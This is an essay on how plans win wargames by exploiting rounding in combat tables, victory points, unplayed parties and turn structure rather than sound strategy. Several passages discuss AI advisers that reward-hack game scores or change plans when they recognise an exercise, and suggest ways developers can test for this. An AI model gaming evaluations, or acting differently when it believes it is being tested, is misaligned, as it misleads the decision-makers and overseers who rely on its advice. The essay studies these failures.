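# Winning the wargame instead of the war: strategic advice that exploits rules, abstractions and turn structure

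## How a wargame represents war, and what counts as exploiting it

A wargame is a model of armed conflict, played without real forces, in which opposing players' decisions shape events and those events shape their later decisions. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a guide to how such games go wrong, dates the American armed forces' use of wargames to the late nineteenth century. Officers use them for training, judging proposed equipment and comparing candidate plans, which the military calls courses of action.

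A wargame uses rules, tables, turns and a fixed end to represent terrain, weapons, time and politics, and none of these substitutes is exact. A player or adviser who studies them closely can find a plan that wins the game but would fail in the war. An adviser here means a person or an AI system that recommends a plan to a decision-maker. The risk grows when the adviser's standing depends on game results, as it would for an AI system that its developers trained or selected by how its plans did in games.

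### The parts of a wargame

In an invented exercise, one side has ten days to capture a port. Wargamers call the friendly side Blue, the opposing side Red and any neutral parties Green. A control team, White, runs the game and usually plays Green.

Weuve and colleagues divided the professional wargame into elements so that designers could look for faults in each. The objectives are what the sponsor wants from the game, such as testing a plan for taking the port or teaching officers how to make one. The scenario gives the opening situation and each side's mission and resources. The data describe the ships and battalions, what they can do, and the physical setting, such as the depth of the harbour. Models, usually lookup tables or formulas, produce results when forces meet. The rules set when each player acts and how the models apply. Players make the decisions. Controllers, who also act as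 umpires, translate those decisions into terms the models can use and tell the players what happened. After the game, analysts ask why the players decided as they did.

Wargames are usually played in turns. The sides give orders, the umpires decide the results (a step called adjudication), and the clock advances by a set span of simulated time. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, calls a game rigidly assessed when fixed rules and tables determine every outcome, and freely assessed when umpires use their judgment. Umpires in freely assessed games sometimes reason backwards from the situation the sponsor needs next, so Rubel holds that such games cannot show who would win. Most games mix rules with judgment, according to Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*.

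The classic tool of rigid assessment is the combat results table. Suppose Blue attacks with 12 strength points and Red defends with 4. The ratio is 3 to 1, so the umpire finds the 3-to-1 column, rolls a die and reads off the result, perhaps a Red retreat. Some tables use no die, so the same ratio always gives the same result. Victory conditions state which results count as winning, often by awarding points, for example for holding the port on day ten or for each battalion that survives.

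The NATO handbook uses the word "wargame" only for games in which people make the decisions. It classes exercises in which software makes the decisions as computer-assisted analysis. An AI adviser may do most of its practice in these exercises, but if the same tables and victory conditions determine their outcomes, the adviser could find the same gaps between game and war.

### Rules that nobody writes down

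Exploiting a game is different from breaking its rules, and the difference is easier to see when kinds of rules are distinguished. *Rules of Play* (2004), a textbook by Katie Salen and Eric Zimmerman, does this in the chapters that begin with *Defining Rules*. Operational rules are the written instructions. In tic-tac-toe, players take turns marking a three-by-three grid, and three marks in a row win. Constituative rules (the spelling is theirs) are the underlying mathematical structure. Salen and Zimmerman illustrate them with a game called 3-to-15, in which players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9 and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Arranging the nine numbers in a magic square shows that 3-to-15 has the same structure as tic-tac-toe.

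Implicit rules are understandings that players share without stating them. A tic-tac-toe player who is about to lose could put off moving forever, because no written rule sets a time limit. Hardly anyone does this, and others would soon stop playing with anyone who did. Stephen Sniderman, who gives this example in his essay *Unwritten Rules*, argues that nobody can spell out all the rules of any such system, and he lists war among these systems.

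In most games the implicit rules are about manners. In a wargame they also include everything about war that the participants take for granted and the rulebook omits, such as ships' need for fuel and the time governments take to approve an attack. Designers leave much of this out on purpose, because a game that included all of it would be unplayable, and they count on the players to fill it in.

When players fill it in, they do so because they have what the philosopher Bernard Suits called the lusory attitude, which means they accept a game's limits for the sake of playing it. Reiland's *Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude* sets out Suits's full definition, in which playing a game means pursuing a goal using only the means the rules permit, where the rules forbid more efficient means, and accepting those rules just because they make the activity possible. A golfer, for example, could carry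 the ball to the hole but chooses not to. Reiland argues that a player can lack the attitude and still be playing. On this view, students in a closed-book exam are playing a game even though the teacher imposed the rules and the students accept them to avoid a failing grade.

An officer who attends an exercise under orders, with a career at stake, may treat it more like an exam than a round of golf. An AI system trained on exercise scores has no lusory attitude, meaning that it does not accept the rules for the sake of playing. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their makers, observes that human players often respect unstated constraints out of common sense or familiarity with the task, while only the constraints that designers implement bind an AI agent.

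An exploit, then, follows the operational rules but breaks the implicit ones. *Breaking the Rules*, a later chapter of Salen and Zimmerman's book, calls this a degenerate strategy and gives an example from real-time strategy games, which are computer wargames without turns. The program steers its troops badly around obstacles, and its formations break up in rough terrain. A player who notices can lure the enemy there repeatedly. Every order is legal, but the advantage comes from a programming weakness and has little to do with generalship. Hobby wargamers call play "gamey" when it is legal and effective but makes no sense in the situation the game represents. An exploit does not prove that a game was carelessly designed. Weuve and colleagues add that the designers may have justified the underlying flaw as a necessary simplification.

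### Faults of score and faults of environment

AI researchers call the same behaviour specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. One of their examples is a student who copies someone else's homework to get a good mark. "Reward hacking" means much the same thing and comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

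Dharna and colleagues sort these cases by what the designer has to fix. In some, the agent uses the game's mechanics as intended but earns points for something nobody wanted, so the designer has to change the scoring. In others, the scoring is reasonable, but a bug or omission in the game lets the agent reach the proper goal by means that should not exist, and the designer has to change the game itself.

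Weuve and colleagues give a wargaming example of a faulty score. The players' stated objective is to defeat a country called Orange. They do so, but start a war with Red in the process. Avoiding that war was an implicit victory condition, and even perfect combat models would not have prevented the failure. The designers may have thought the condition too obvious to write down, and players who hold junior posts in real life are especially likely to miss it.

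The Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, which Rubel describes, is an example of a faulty environment. The scenario opened on the brink of war, and Blue had to act fast in the first exchanges to avoid catastrophic casualties. That aim was reasonable, but the control team used a small cell of experts to play Blue's national leadership, and the game's directors pressured the cell to decide quickly and aggressively. Blue's commanders were able to strike first and won a smashing victory. The judgment after the game was that fast, networked command was a very good thing. Rubel thinks the national leadership in the game was too unrealistic to support any such conclusion. Blue's players need not have intended to exploit anything, because a plan can benefit from a gap in the game without its author knowing that the gap is there.

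Dharna and colleagues concede that the boundary is fuzzy, because score and environment together define the task. One StarCraft II benchmark in their collection produced faults of both kinds. In the war with Red, White could repair the score by deducting points for starting the war, or repair the environment by playing Red's entry so realistically that Blue loses its gains. The distinction is still worth keeping, because effort spent on the wrong repair can be wasted. Designers might add detail to the combat model when the fault is in what the game scores, or improve the victory conditions when the fault is a simulated cabinet that approves every attack within minutes.

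### What makes a plan a rule exploit

A rule exploit is a plan whose advantage comes from a difference between the game and reality. The advantage would disappear if someone corrected that difference, left the rest of the game unchanged and played the plan again.

In the port example, the rules let troops unload across an open beach as fast as at a pier. Plan A lands the whole force on the beach and wins 70 games in 100, while plan B seizes a pier first and wins 60 (all the numbers here are made up). The designers then correct the unloading rate. If plan A drops to 40 wins while plan B stays at about 59, plan A's lead came from the beach rule and the plan was a rule exploit. If plan A drops only to 66, most of its lead came from something else, perhaps surprise, and it is a decent plan that happened to benefit from a generous rule. Results in between are possible. If the lead shrinks from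 ten games to three, most of it came from the faulty rule.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* states the core of this idea formally. In that 2026 paper, T and T′ are two models of how the world responds to actions, π and π′ are two policies (rules for choosing actions), and J_T(π) is the score that π can expect in a world that follows T. The two models are exploitable if some pair of policies gives

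J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

Under the paper's definition, the score stays fixed while the world changes, and the ranking of the policies reverses. This happens to plans A and B when the unloading rate changes. The paper compares its definition with an earlier one of reward hacking, by Skalse and colleagues, in which the world stays fixed and the ranking reverses because one scoring function is swapped for another. The two definitions correspond to faults of environment and faults of score. The formulas don't show which of the two models is closer to the truth or which detail caused the reversal. An analyst has to establish both to judge that a particular plan is a rule exploit.

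Evidence from AI testing supports considering how much a loophole helps, as well as whether one is present. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) compared language models' win rates with and without a triggered exploit in games that contained known loopholes. Reading a planted file with the solution reliably improved results. Logical bugs in the games were less consistent: some clearly helped, while others were hard to turn into wins. So a plan can use a loophole and gain very little from it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, calls for reports of reward hacking to state whether the behaviour persists when the loophole is closed.

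Exploiting a wargame differs from cheating, which means secretly breaking the operational rules. Enforcing the existing rules stops cheating, but an exploit breaks no written rule, so stopping it requires writing a new rule or changing an old one.

Luck can look like an exploit when a game runs only once. Rubel describes a classroom game in which a small Red force heavily damaged a larger Blue fleet after a run of very lucky rolls. Red scored a hit only on a one or a two on a ten-sided die, and the chance of five such rolls in a row is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 3 in 10,000. A Blue player complained that this was "a dice game, not a capabilities game". Replaying a game under the same rules helps distinguish the two, because an exploit keeps working until the rule changes, while a lucky streak probably won't recur. Rubel notes, however, that most wargames are never replayed.

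A surprising but sound plan is the hardest thing to distinguish from an exploit. A famous example is Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go players learn to make that type of move on the third or fourth line. AlphaGo made it on the fifth, and some onlookers suspected an operator's mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game. Move 37 could not have been a rule exploit in the sense used here, because Go does not represent anything else, so there is no outside reality to correct its rules against.

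When a game represents something real, a strategy that wins the game may not work in reality. Dharna and colleagues recount how Diplodocus, a program from Meta, played Diplomacy, a board game set in Europe before the First World War. It ran Germany, traditionally an army power in the game, mainly as a naval one. An expert player found the approach extremely unintuitive and extremely effective. It was a real discovery about how to play Diplomacy, but it would be worth nothing as advice to a German admiralty until someone had checked how much of its success depended on the game's board.

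Most AI systems eventually get that check in the real world. Researchers watch a video of the agent's behaviour or put the robot on a real floor, see that something is wrong and repair the task. Strategic advice seldom gets such a check. The war that would test the plan for the port may never come, and if it does, the two sides will fight it once, in circumstances that no exercise quite matched. Rubel reports that wargamers also have no accepted criteria for deciding whether a game is fatally flawed, and that organisational politics too often settles the reputation of the prominent ones. Allied Command Transformation warns that wargames are neither reproducible nor predictive and do not validate anything by themselves. Weuve and colleagues, following Perla's earlier textbook, advise using a game's models to move play along, not to measure how well a player did. Developers who score an adviser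 by its exercise results are using the models to measure performance, and they may have no other score to compare with the result.

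## Players who dispute the premises of an exercise

A Blue player who notices that the rules let troops unload across the beach implausibly fast can build a plan on the rule or object to it. Wargamers call it "fighting the scenario" when a player disputes or refuses the premises of an exercise instead of making decisions within them. Objecting and exploiting can both begin with a player spotting a difference between the game and the war, so a designer who silences the objectors may never hear about the flaws that other players are using.

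The Hoover Institution's *Facilitator Game Overview* is a guide for people who run a crisis game involving nuclear command systems. Five or six players act as the cabinet of a fictional country, Our State, in a crisis with a rival called Other State, and have up to 50 minutes to agree on a written response. The guide tells facilitators to expect some groups to work slowly, ask unexpected questions or fight the scenario. It does not define fighting the scenario, which can cover several kinds of behaviour with different causes.

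The simplest form of dispute is denying a premise. Suppose the port scenario states that Red will keep its reserve battalions inland until day six. A Blue officer objects that the enemy would never do that, and plans for the reserve to arrive on day three. The officer may know something the designers don't. But Weuve and colleagues describe two habits that mislead people who play Red, and either could also produce a confident claim about what Red would do. One is mirror imaging, or assuming that the enemy thinks as one's own side does. The other is sticking too rigidly to the accepted account of the enemy's doctrine.

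Other players accept the premises but refuse to decide. When asked whether to land with half the fleet still at sea, they request another briefing or hand in a plan that commits them to nothing. Allied Command Transformation attributes some refusals to players' fear that others will judge them for a wrong choice, and treats this fear as a feature of NATO's culture that designers have to plan for. A more realistic scenario wouldn't remove it. Weuve and colleagues also cite boredom, and frustration when players can't see that their choices change anything. Such players may stop playing altogether, and others tend to follow them.

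A player can also use knowledge of the exercise to escape its dilemma. In the port scenario, Blue might have to choose between sending every battalion ashore and holding some back in case a neighbouring country joins the war. A player notices that nobody is playing the neighbour, and so sends everything. This player has made a clear decision and disputed nothing aloud, but has not weighed the risk the designers were asking about. This is close to a rule exploit, since the plan might fail if someone were playing the neighbour.

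Some players depart from an exercise's premises by mistake. In *Build a Smart Exercise and Respond to the Unexpected*, Riecker discusses a captain whose defensive methods circumvented the intent of a military exercise. Riecker applauds the initial defence, which may have been what the captain had learned to do, and blames a misunderstanding about what the exercise was for.

### Spoil-sports and unsportsmanlike players

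Salen and Zimmerman sort players into five types, which Weuve and colleagues applied to military games. Standard players generally follow the rules and have the lusory attitude, but have no particular stake in the game. Dedicated players are similar but more zealous, and they tolerate far more complicated games. Unsportsmanlike players obey the written rules but break the unwritten ones because they badly want to win. Cheaters break the written rules as well, but secretly, because they still acknowledge the rules' authority. Spoil-sports refuse to acknowledge the game at all and are willing to wreck it for everyone else.

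Spoil-sports and unsportsmanlike players may annoy a game director equally, but they need different remedies. A more accurate unloading table won't win over a spoil-sport who thinks the port exercise is absurd. The director has to restore that player's willingness to play by explaining what the game is for or offering a role with real choices, or, failing that, find someone else. An unsportsmanlike player already accepts the scenario and is using the beach rule to win. Explaining the game's purpose might shame that player into restraint, but the next player could still exploit the rule, so the designers have to correct it.

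Weuve and colleagues warn that players move between types, even within one game. An officer who argues that the beach rule is wrong, and loses the argument, may land the whole force on the beach in the next turn. The types also describe only how players treat the game, not whether their objections are correct. An officer who holds up play over a false premise may care more about the exercise than anyone else in the room.

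### When an objection matters

A game's results hold only under its premises, which gives players a reason to object to a premise they think is false. A false premise makes worthless only the decisions that depend on it, although the case for objecting extends this to every decision that follows. A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the doubt has to be to justify an objection.

Suppose that a slow landing wins 70 games in 100 if Red's reserve arrives on day six, but only 30 if it arrives on day three. A quick assault wins 55 if the reserve arrives on day six and 50 if it arrives on day three. If p is the probability that the reserve arrives early, the slow landing wins 70 − 40p games in 100 on average and the assault wins 55 − 5p, so the slow landing is better only when p is below about 0.43. An officer who puts the chance of an early arrival at one in ten may be right that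 the designers ignored it, but still has no reason to switch to the assault. An officer who puts it at six in ten has good reason to distrust the exercise's main result.

An objection can also be true but irrelevant to the game's purpose. Weuve and colleagues count it as a fault when a scenario offers fewer options than players would really have, unless the game's objectives require the restriction. A sponsor who wants to test military options may need a scenario that rules out diplomacy, even though a real government would try diplomacy first.

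Expert objections are also evidence about the scenario, because sponsors invite experts for knowledge that the designers may lack. In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), a working group of experienced wargamers listed confronting and challenging assumptions among the characteristics of useful games. In some games, judging the premises is the players' main job. The US Army War College's *Strategic Wargaming Series Handbook* (Markley, 2015) describes "alternative futures" games, in which players receive two or more imagined futures and look for signs that each is emerging. The organisers may also ask players which future they find most plausible.

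Rubel found the stand-in national leadership in the Global War Game of 2000 unrealistic, and an objection of this kind would have been useful there. A Blue commander who raised it would have had a strong point, but would have been arguing against Blue's own victory.

Designers have reason to doubt that players often do that. Weuve and colleagues observe that games meet more resistance when they violate cultural norms, and that the armed services tie intense self-worth to particular missions, such as air superiority in the US Air Force. Players are likely to object to a premise in which Blue loses control of the air on day one, whether or not it is realistic.

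Downes-Martin (2012), in *Your boss, players and sponsor*, worries instead that senior players know operations but not game design. They are tempted to redesign the game from the moment they arrive, and rarely have the skills to foresee how a late change will affect the rest of it. In one game Downes-Martin watched, a retired three-star officer leading a team redesigned the game during play, and the director lacked the skill and moral courage to intervene. The change seriously damaged the results for the sponsor, a serving four-star officer.

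This is evidence that redesigning a game midway can harm it, but it is weaker evidence about objecting. Downes-Martin allows that such an idea might have been a good one at the design stage, but names neither the game nor the change, so a reader can't tell whether the retired officer had spotted a real flaw. The claim that players object out of self-interest rests on wargamers' experience, without a count of how many objections turned out to be self-serving.

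If the designers are nevertheless right about motives, complaints would come mostly from players whom a premise hurts. Blue will protest if the rules make unloading on the beach too slow, but has good reason to keep quiet if they make it too fast. That flaw can survive for as long as only Blue knows about it. Red has a reason to complain because the fast beach hurts it, so a director who wants to find the flaws that favour Blue should listen to Red's complaints, even though they are self-serving. The working group of 2017 advised putting sponsors and key stakeholders on the Red side and never on Blue, which would also give them a motive to notice such flaws.

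### How facilitators respond

Much of the work of preventing these disputes happens before play. In *War Gamers' Handbook*, the Naval War College's guide, Burns asks for a scenario plausible enough for players to accept their roles, with no more detail than the objectives require. A template from the American Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program explicitly states the assumptions that the scenario is plausible, events occur as presented, and all players receive information at the same time. It also says participants should accept that every exercise has artificial features and not let these spoil their participation.

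Designers may call a scenario plausible when it isn't, and the 2017 working group wanted them to check their assumptions with experts before finishing the design. Downes-Martin also recommends meeting senior players early to explain the sponsor's objectives and adopt any good ideas they have. Candidates who won't commit to playing the game as designed should generally not be selected as players.

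How far a designer can give way to players' objections depends partly on where the scenario came from. Burns distinguishes scenarios that the sponsor's problem requires from those that designers choose later to suit the game. If the sponsor wants to know whether the fleet can take a specific port from a specific enemy, changing the enemy changes the question. But any plausible port will do for a game about how two headquarters share information, so the director can concede a point about Red's reserve with little effect on what the sponsor learns.

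Once play has begun, the Hoover Institution wants facilitators to note the problem and carry on. They read from a script, add no information about the scenario, and answer most questions with "consult the materials provided" or "use your best judgment". They are this strict because the organisers run the same game with different groups and use the data in academic work, and telling one cabinet more about Other State's leader would change the game for that cabinet. Players who disagree with their cabinet's plan can record their dissent in a survey afterwards. But a group that has to use its own judgement about a missing fact will supply its own premise, and unless somebody writes it down, the analysts won't know what the group assumed.

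Changing the premise during play is riskier. *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016) warns that holding rigidly to a design can produce slow play, unhappy participants and less useful data, but that improvised changes can upset parts of the design that depend on one another. It advises making changes thoughtfully and, in most cases, explaining them to the players as well as the analysts. The standard cautionary example is Millennium Challenge, a 2002 American exercise whose organisers changed the rules without clearly justifying the changes and lost the players' faith.

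If a senior player insists on a redesign, Downes-Martin recommends that the director ask the player to return to the original game. If that fails, the director stops play and calls in the sponsor and the director's own superiors. If the superiors order the change, the director makes it and documents its likely effects.

Playing a second game is often a better way to settle the dispute. The Hoover exercise gives the same players a second, slightly different scenario, which they treat as a separate event and answer within 30 minutes. That scenario was planned in advance, but a director could handle a disputed premise the same way, by finishing the game with Red's reserve arriving on day six and then playing again with it arriving on day three. If the group chooses the same plan both times, and the plan does about as well, the dispute probably didn't matter much.

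### A language model in the player's seat

A language model that plays Blue can do any of these things in writing. If it is told that Red's reserve will wait until day six, it may reply that no competent commander would wait. Developers can borrow the facilitators' method and give the model one place for objections and another for the plan, which it has to make under the stated premise. They can also run the scenario a hundred times and count the objections, but this is weaker evidence than asking a hundred experts, because a model that is wrong about Red's doctrine will probably repeat the mistake in many of the runs.

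Refusals are hard to score. A model might be able to win 60 of 100 scenarios if it played them all, but decline 20, including 18 that it would have lost. If the developers drop the refusals, it wins 58 of 80, or 72.5 per cent, and looks like a better strategist because it avoided the hard cases. If they count refusals as defeats, it scores 58 per cent, and training on that score rewards the model for submitting a plan even when declining was the right advice. It is better to report the refusals separately, along with the model's stated reasons.

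A model's remark that the situation looks like an exercise need not be alarming, since human players also know that they are in one, and the Hoover script is marked "for exercise only". The knowledge matters if it changes the plan, as it did for the player who saw that nobody was playing the neighbour. Developers can test for this by removing the signs of an exercise, keeping the military problem the same and comparing the plans over many runs. A consistent difference would mean that the model's exercise results are a poor guide to the advice it would give in a war. The absence of any remark proves little, because a model can respond to a cue without mentioning it.

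When scores depend only on winning, a player gains nothing by objecting to the beach rule but wins games by using it. Developers who select for victories will therefore tend to get the unsportsmanlike player and lose the objector, although a commander planning a real landing would want to hear the objection.

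## Winning through mastery of combat tables and points

The combat table and victory points are in the rulebook for everyone to read. Even without a flaw as obvious as the beach rule, an unsportsmanlike player who studies them closely can win games through arithmetic that has no counterpart in war.

Hobbyists would call much of this gamey. The *Glossary* of Tactical Wargamer, a hobby website, explains the term by drawing on the manual of *Combat Mission: Beyond Overlord*, a computer wargame from 2000. One example is sending unarmoured troop carriers forward so that hidden anti-tank guns fire at them and reveal their positions. The trick works especially well against a computer opponent, which often fails to recognise it, while a human opponent may hold fire.

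Carriers might draw fire in a real battle too, but a commander would lose the crews, while the player loses only a few low-value pieces. Gamey play therefore overlaps with rule exploits but isn't the same thing. Calling a tactic "gamey" means judging that no real commander would use it, and that judgement can be wrong. To find out whether this tactic is a rule exploit, someone has to penalise the player realistically for losing the carriers and see whether the tactic still helps.

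### The thirtieth strength point

In *The Complete Wargames Handbook*, James Dunnigan (1997), who designed many commercial wargames, tells players to begin by trying to "crack the system" by looking for the quirks that determine how a game flows and, above all, studying the combat results table. Most such tables round the ratio of strengths, so that 3.2 to 1 becomes 3 to 1. Nearly all have a break point, usually the 3 to 1 column, where the attacker begins to have the advantage.

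Consider an invented table that always rounds down. The attacker wins on one face of a six-sided die in the 1-to-1 column, on three faces in the 2-to-1 column and on five in the 3-to-1 column. The alternative is to interpolate, which means reading a value between two columns in proportion to the exact ratio. For a ratio r between 2 and 3, the interpolated chance of winning is 1/2 + (r − 2)/3. Against a defender with 10 strength points, the two methods give these results:

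| Attacker's strength | Column used | Chance of winning, rounding down | Chance of winning, interpolating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 25 | 2 to 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 29 | 2 to 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 30 | 3 to 1 | 83% | 83% |

When the table rounds down, the thirtieth attack point adds 33 percentage points to the attacker's chances, and the nine points before it add nothing. With interpolation, the thirtieth point adds about 3. The defender can also exploit the rounding by adding one point to make the ratio 30 to 11 instead of 30 to 10. This rounds down to 2 to 1 and cuts the attacker's chances from 83 per cent to 50.

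Combat tables reasonably reward superior numbers, which help in war. Designers round the odds to save players arithmetic, not because they think the last thirtieth of a force decides a battle. But players know where the thresholds are, and they move units around until each attack has just enough strength to reach the next column of the table. Hobbyists call this factor counting, after the combat factors printed on the pieces.

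Suppose Blue has 58 points to use against two Red battalions of 10 points each. A commander who divides the force evenly makes two attacks of 29 points, both of which round down to 2 to 1, and wins one battle on average. A factor counter shifts one point and attacks with 30 and 28. The first attack is now at 3 to 1 and has a five-in-six chance of winning, while the second still has three in six, so Blue wins 1.33 battles on average. If the odds were interpolated instead of rounded, both plans would win 1.6 battles on average. The factor counter's advantage comes entirely from the rounding, which makes the plan a rule exploit in the strict sense.

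The trick also depends on knowing Red's strength exactly, as board game players usually do. If Red's battalion is equally likely to have 9, 10 or 11 points, the thirtieth point matters only when the true figure is 10, so its average value falls from 33 percentage points to 11. A commander in a real war has much vaguer estimates and would have no reason to care about the thirtieth point.

An AI adviser could reach the same plan without looking for a loophole. If its developers let it compare thousands of ways to divide the force and keep the ones that win most often, the split of 30 and 28 will beat the even split, but the results won't show that rounding was the reason.

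### Attacks made to satisfy a rule

Many board wargames force units into combat. The *VitW Standard Rules* require Allied units to attack adjacent German units in the combat phase. Dunnigan describes other games in which the obligation comes from a zone of control, the ring of spaces around a unit where enemy units have to stop and often have to fight. Such rules reflect the fact that troops in close contact with an enemy can't simply ignore it.

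Players usually get around the rule with a sacrificial attack, which hobbyists call a soak-off. Suppose 32 points of Blue troops are next to two Red units of 10 points each, and Blue has to attack both. If Blue splits its force evenly, each attack has odds of 1.6 to 1, which round down to 1 to 1 and give it a one-in-six chance of success. Blue does much better by sending 30 points against the first unit and 2 against the second. The small attack is hopeless, but it satisfies the rule and leaves the main attack with a five-in-six chance.

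Real armies do make secondary attacks to hold an enemy in place, but it is artificial that 2 points hold the second Red unit as well as 20 would. If a holding attack required at least 5 points, Blue would have 27 left for the main attack, which would drop to the 2-to-1 column.

A player can also exploit the enemy's obligation to attack. Dunnigan recommends advancing after a victory partly to occupy good defensive ground next to enemy units, because the rules will then force them to attack at bad odds. A real enemy could dig in and wait, or shell the defenders.

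Most board wargames divide the map into hexagons, and players can exploit this grid too. Dunnigan wants defenders to follow one doctrine with "virtually religious zeal", which is to form a straight line along the grain of the grid (a row of hexagons that share sides), with one empty space between units. The enemy can then attack each unit from only two spaces, instead of the three available when the line runs against the grain.

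If each space can hold 10 points of attackers, a defender with 10 points faces at most 20 points in the first case and 30 in the second. Under the invented table, this raises the attacker's chances from 50 to 83 per cent. Turning the printed grid by 30 degrees would produce that change even if the troops and hills stayed the same.

Much of Dunnigan's other advice would be sound in a war. Dunnigan calls weak, slow units "generally garbage" and advises putting them in the front line to absorb the first blow, with strong, fast units behind them as a reserve. Dunnigan remarks that soldiers have accepted such principles for several thousand years. We can't tell from the result of a game whether a player who wins this way has learned about reserves or about the combat table.

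### Cadets who slip into playing only to win

The difference matters to military schools because they use wargames to teach tactics. Anders Frank, a researcher at Sweden's National Defence College, studied cadets playing a wargame to learn ground warfare. In *Gaming the Game* (2012), Frank proposed the term "gamer mode" for the attitude of players who do whatever best helps them win, even when it works against what the game is supposed to teach.

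Gamer mode came and went in every session Frank analysed, which suggests that it is a state players slip into more than a fixed personality type. This fits the observation by Weuve and colleagues that players change type within a game. The cadets also understood the wargame differently from how their instructors expected, so some of what looked like playing to win may have been an honest misreading of the exercise.

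Frank's doctoral thesis, *Gamer Mode* (2015), traces the problem to the fact that games are both systems of rules and fictions that represent a world. Players may attend to the rules, the fiction or both at different moments. The cadet who moves a piece to reach 3 to 1 is attending to the rules, but a minute later may be worrying about an exposed flank as an officer would.

Victory points may encourage the attitude even when they reward what the mission requires. Suppose a battalion has to take a bridge, and the game awards points for holding the bridge's hexagon at the end. The points can change how many losses a player will accept to get there. The rules let a support unit occupy the hexagon just as an infantry company can, and if the score counts only the hexagon, the unit's losses don't lower it. A player in gamer mode then has no reason to keep support units out of the fighting, as a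 careful commander would try to do. Removing the points is one possible remedy, though players could still exploit the combat table.

An instructor can't identify gamer mode from losses alone. Units can end a game in bad shape because their commander was clumsy, because the opponent was good, or because the commander correctly judged that the objective was worth the losses. For example, an officer ordered to hold the bridge at all costs might commit the support units too, which wouldn't mean the officer was playing for points.

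A result that players don't believe can also trigger gamer mode. Frank's earlier paper, *Unexpected game calculations in educational wargaming* (2011), followed cadets who played a commercial strategic wargame during a course in war science. The program sometimes calculated battle outcomes that struck them as unrealistic. Such incidents can lead players to reject the game as an accurate portrayal of warfare, and players who no longer believe the fiction have only the rules to guide their play. But the incidents also made cadets curious, and they looked for possible explanations. Frank argued that this could help them learn more.

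### The case for playing hard

Frank's finding about curiosity suggests a defence of gamey play, that people learn little from a game they can't play. Dunnigan divides wargamers into those who play to win and those who play to learn history, and recommends many of the same techniques to both. The designer chose the game's numbers to produce historical effects, so a player who analyses them is also analysing the designer's account of the battle.

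Dunnigan's own example is a 1980 game about the Battle of the Bulge, the German offensive of December 1944. On turn one, the Germans have 57 strength points in play and the Americans have 24. By turn six, reinforcements have put the Americans ahead by 81 to 75, and by turn eighteen they lead by 114 to 94. A player who counts factors this way learns something true about the campaign, that the Germans had to win early or probably not at all.

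The defence works less well for the thirtieth strength point. The designer included the reinforcement schedule to represent the arrival of American divisions, and the rounding to save time. The rulebook doesn't mark which numbers represent the war and which only simplify play. A player who masters both the schedule and the rounding will win more often, but only the schedule is worth remembering after the game.

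Players can also learn from a game without mastering its rules if someone else applies them. In *Wargaming in Professional Military Education*, Walters (2021), a retired Marine colonel, describes running a very complex tactical game for officers who knew only enough to make basic decisions. Walters translated their orders into moves. Players who never see the combat table can't count factors to reach a particular column. This approach requires an expert who knows the game thoroughly, and many schools don't have one.

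Walters nevertheless wants students to compete. Winning motivates people even though it isn't the point of an educational game, and repeated defeats push them to improve. An instructor who stopped every attempt to win by unusual means would probably get less effort from students. One of Walters's courses uses *Battle for Moscow*, a simple game about the German advance of 1941. New players tend to copy the historical plan and advance in both the north and the south. Some notice that the southern ground looks better for tanks and put all their mechanised forces there.

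In the discussion afterwards, the class compares this plan with what the German commanders did and asks why the commanders didn't do the same. The main reasons were supply difficulties and lack of time, which ruled out combining the two advances in the south. The game allows a plan that the real campaign didn't, and the students understand the campaign better because someone explained the difference. Without that discussion, they might have concluded that the German generals had missed an easy win. Walters therefore argues that a review should cover the lessons players should *not* take from a game as well as those they should.

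Alme and Hvidsten (2022), in *To Learn or not to Learn*, base a general argument on this division between playing and reviewing. Teachers commonly try to reduce the features of a wargame that seem to get in the way of learning. Drawing on John Dewey's educational theory, Alme and Hvidsten argue that these features are harmless or even desirable during play, because students need them to enter fully into the experience. Learning suffers, they argue, when students fail to switch to reflection afterwards. Their evidence comes from earlier research, interviews with students and professionals, and their own experience of running games. It makes the argument plausible but does not measure how much students learn.

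If they are right, a cadet can play as ruthlessly as the rules permit, provided an honest review follows. The argument assumes that the player can step out of the game and reconsider. Developers who train an AI adviser on the final score give it experience of the game but no chance to reflect on it, unless they add a step that penalizes plans for relying on the combat table.

The other defence of gamey play is that it finds faults in games. StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2002), an unsigned article on a military news site, says that some wargamers play to win, some study the history, most play for recreation, and some are "crackers". A cracker treats a game as a mathematical system and works out how to beat opponents by exploiting its weaknesses. The ultimate goal is to find a flaw that makes the game unplayable for anyone who knows about it. The article recommends having one or two crackers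 test any new game so that designers can fix the flaws they find. EURISKO showed in the early 1980s that programs can do this too, by searching the rules of a fleet-design game.

Crackers are valuable when a wargame is being tested, but they are a nuisance in the exercise itself. StrategyPage warns that the results of professional wargames can vary greatly with the kinds of player on each team, and that the professionals generally don't recognise this. It gives no figures, but the combat table shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose the sponsor wants to know whether a new radio helps Blue, and the team with the radio happens to include a cracker. That team attacks with 30 and 28, while the other attacks with 29 and 29, and it wins a third more battles. An analyst who looked only at the victories would credit the radio. Having the teams swap equipment and play again would help to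 expose the mistake, because the cracker's team would still win more battles without the radio.

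## Exploits created by turn order and time steps

Turns simplify time, much as combat tables simplify odds, and players can exploit this simplification too. In a war both sides act continuously and at once, but designers have to divide that activity into turns and decide who acts in each one and when players learn what has happened. Mark Herman, a designer interviewed by Perla and Markowitz for *Conversations with Wargamers* (2009), called managing time the main technical difficulty in games that cover several levels of command. Troops under fire decide in seconds, while a government may decide after a daily briefing.

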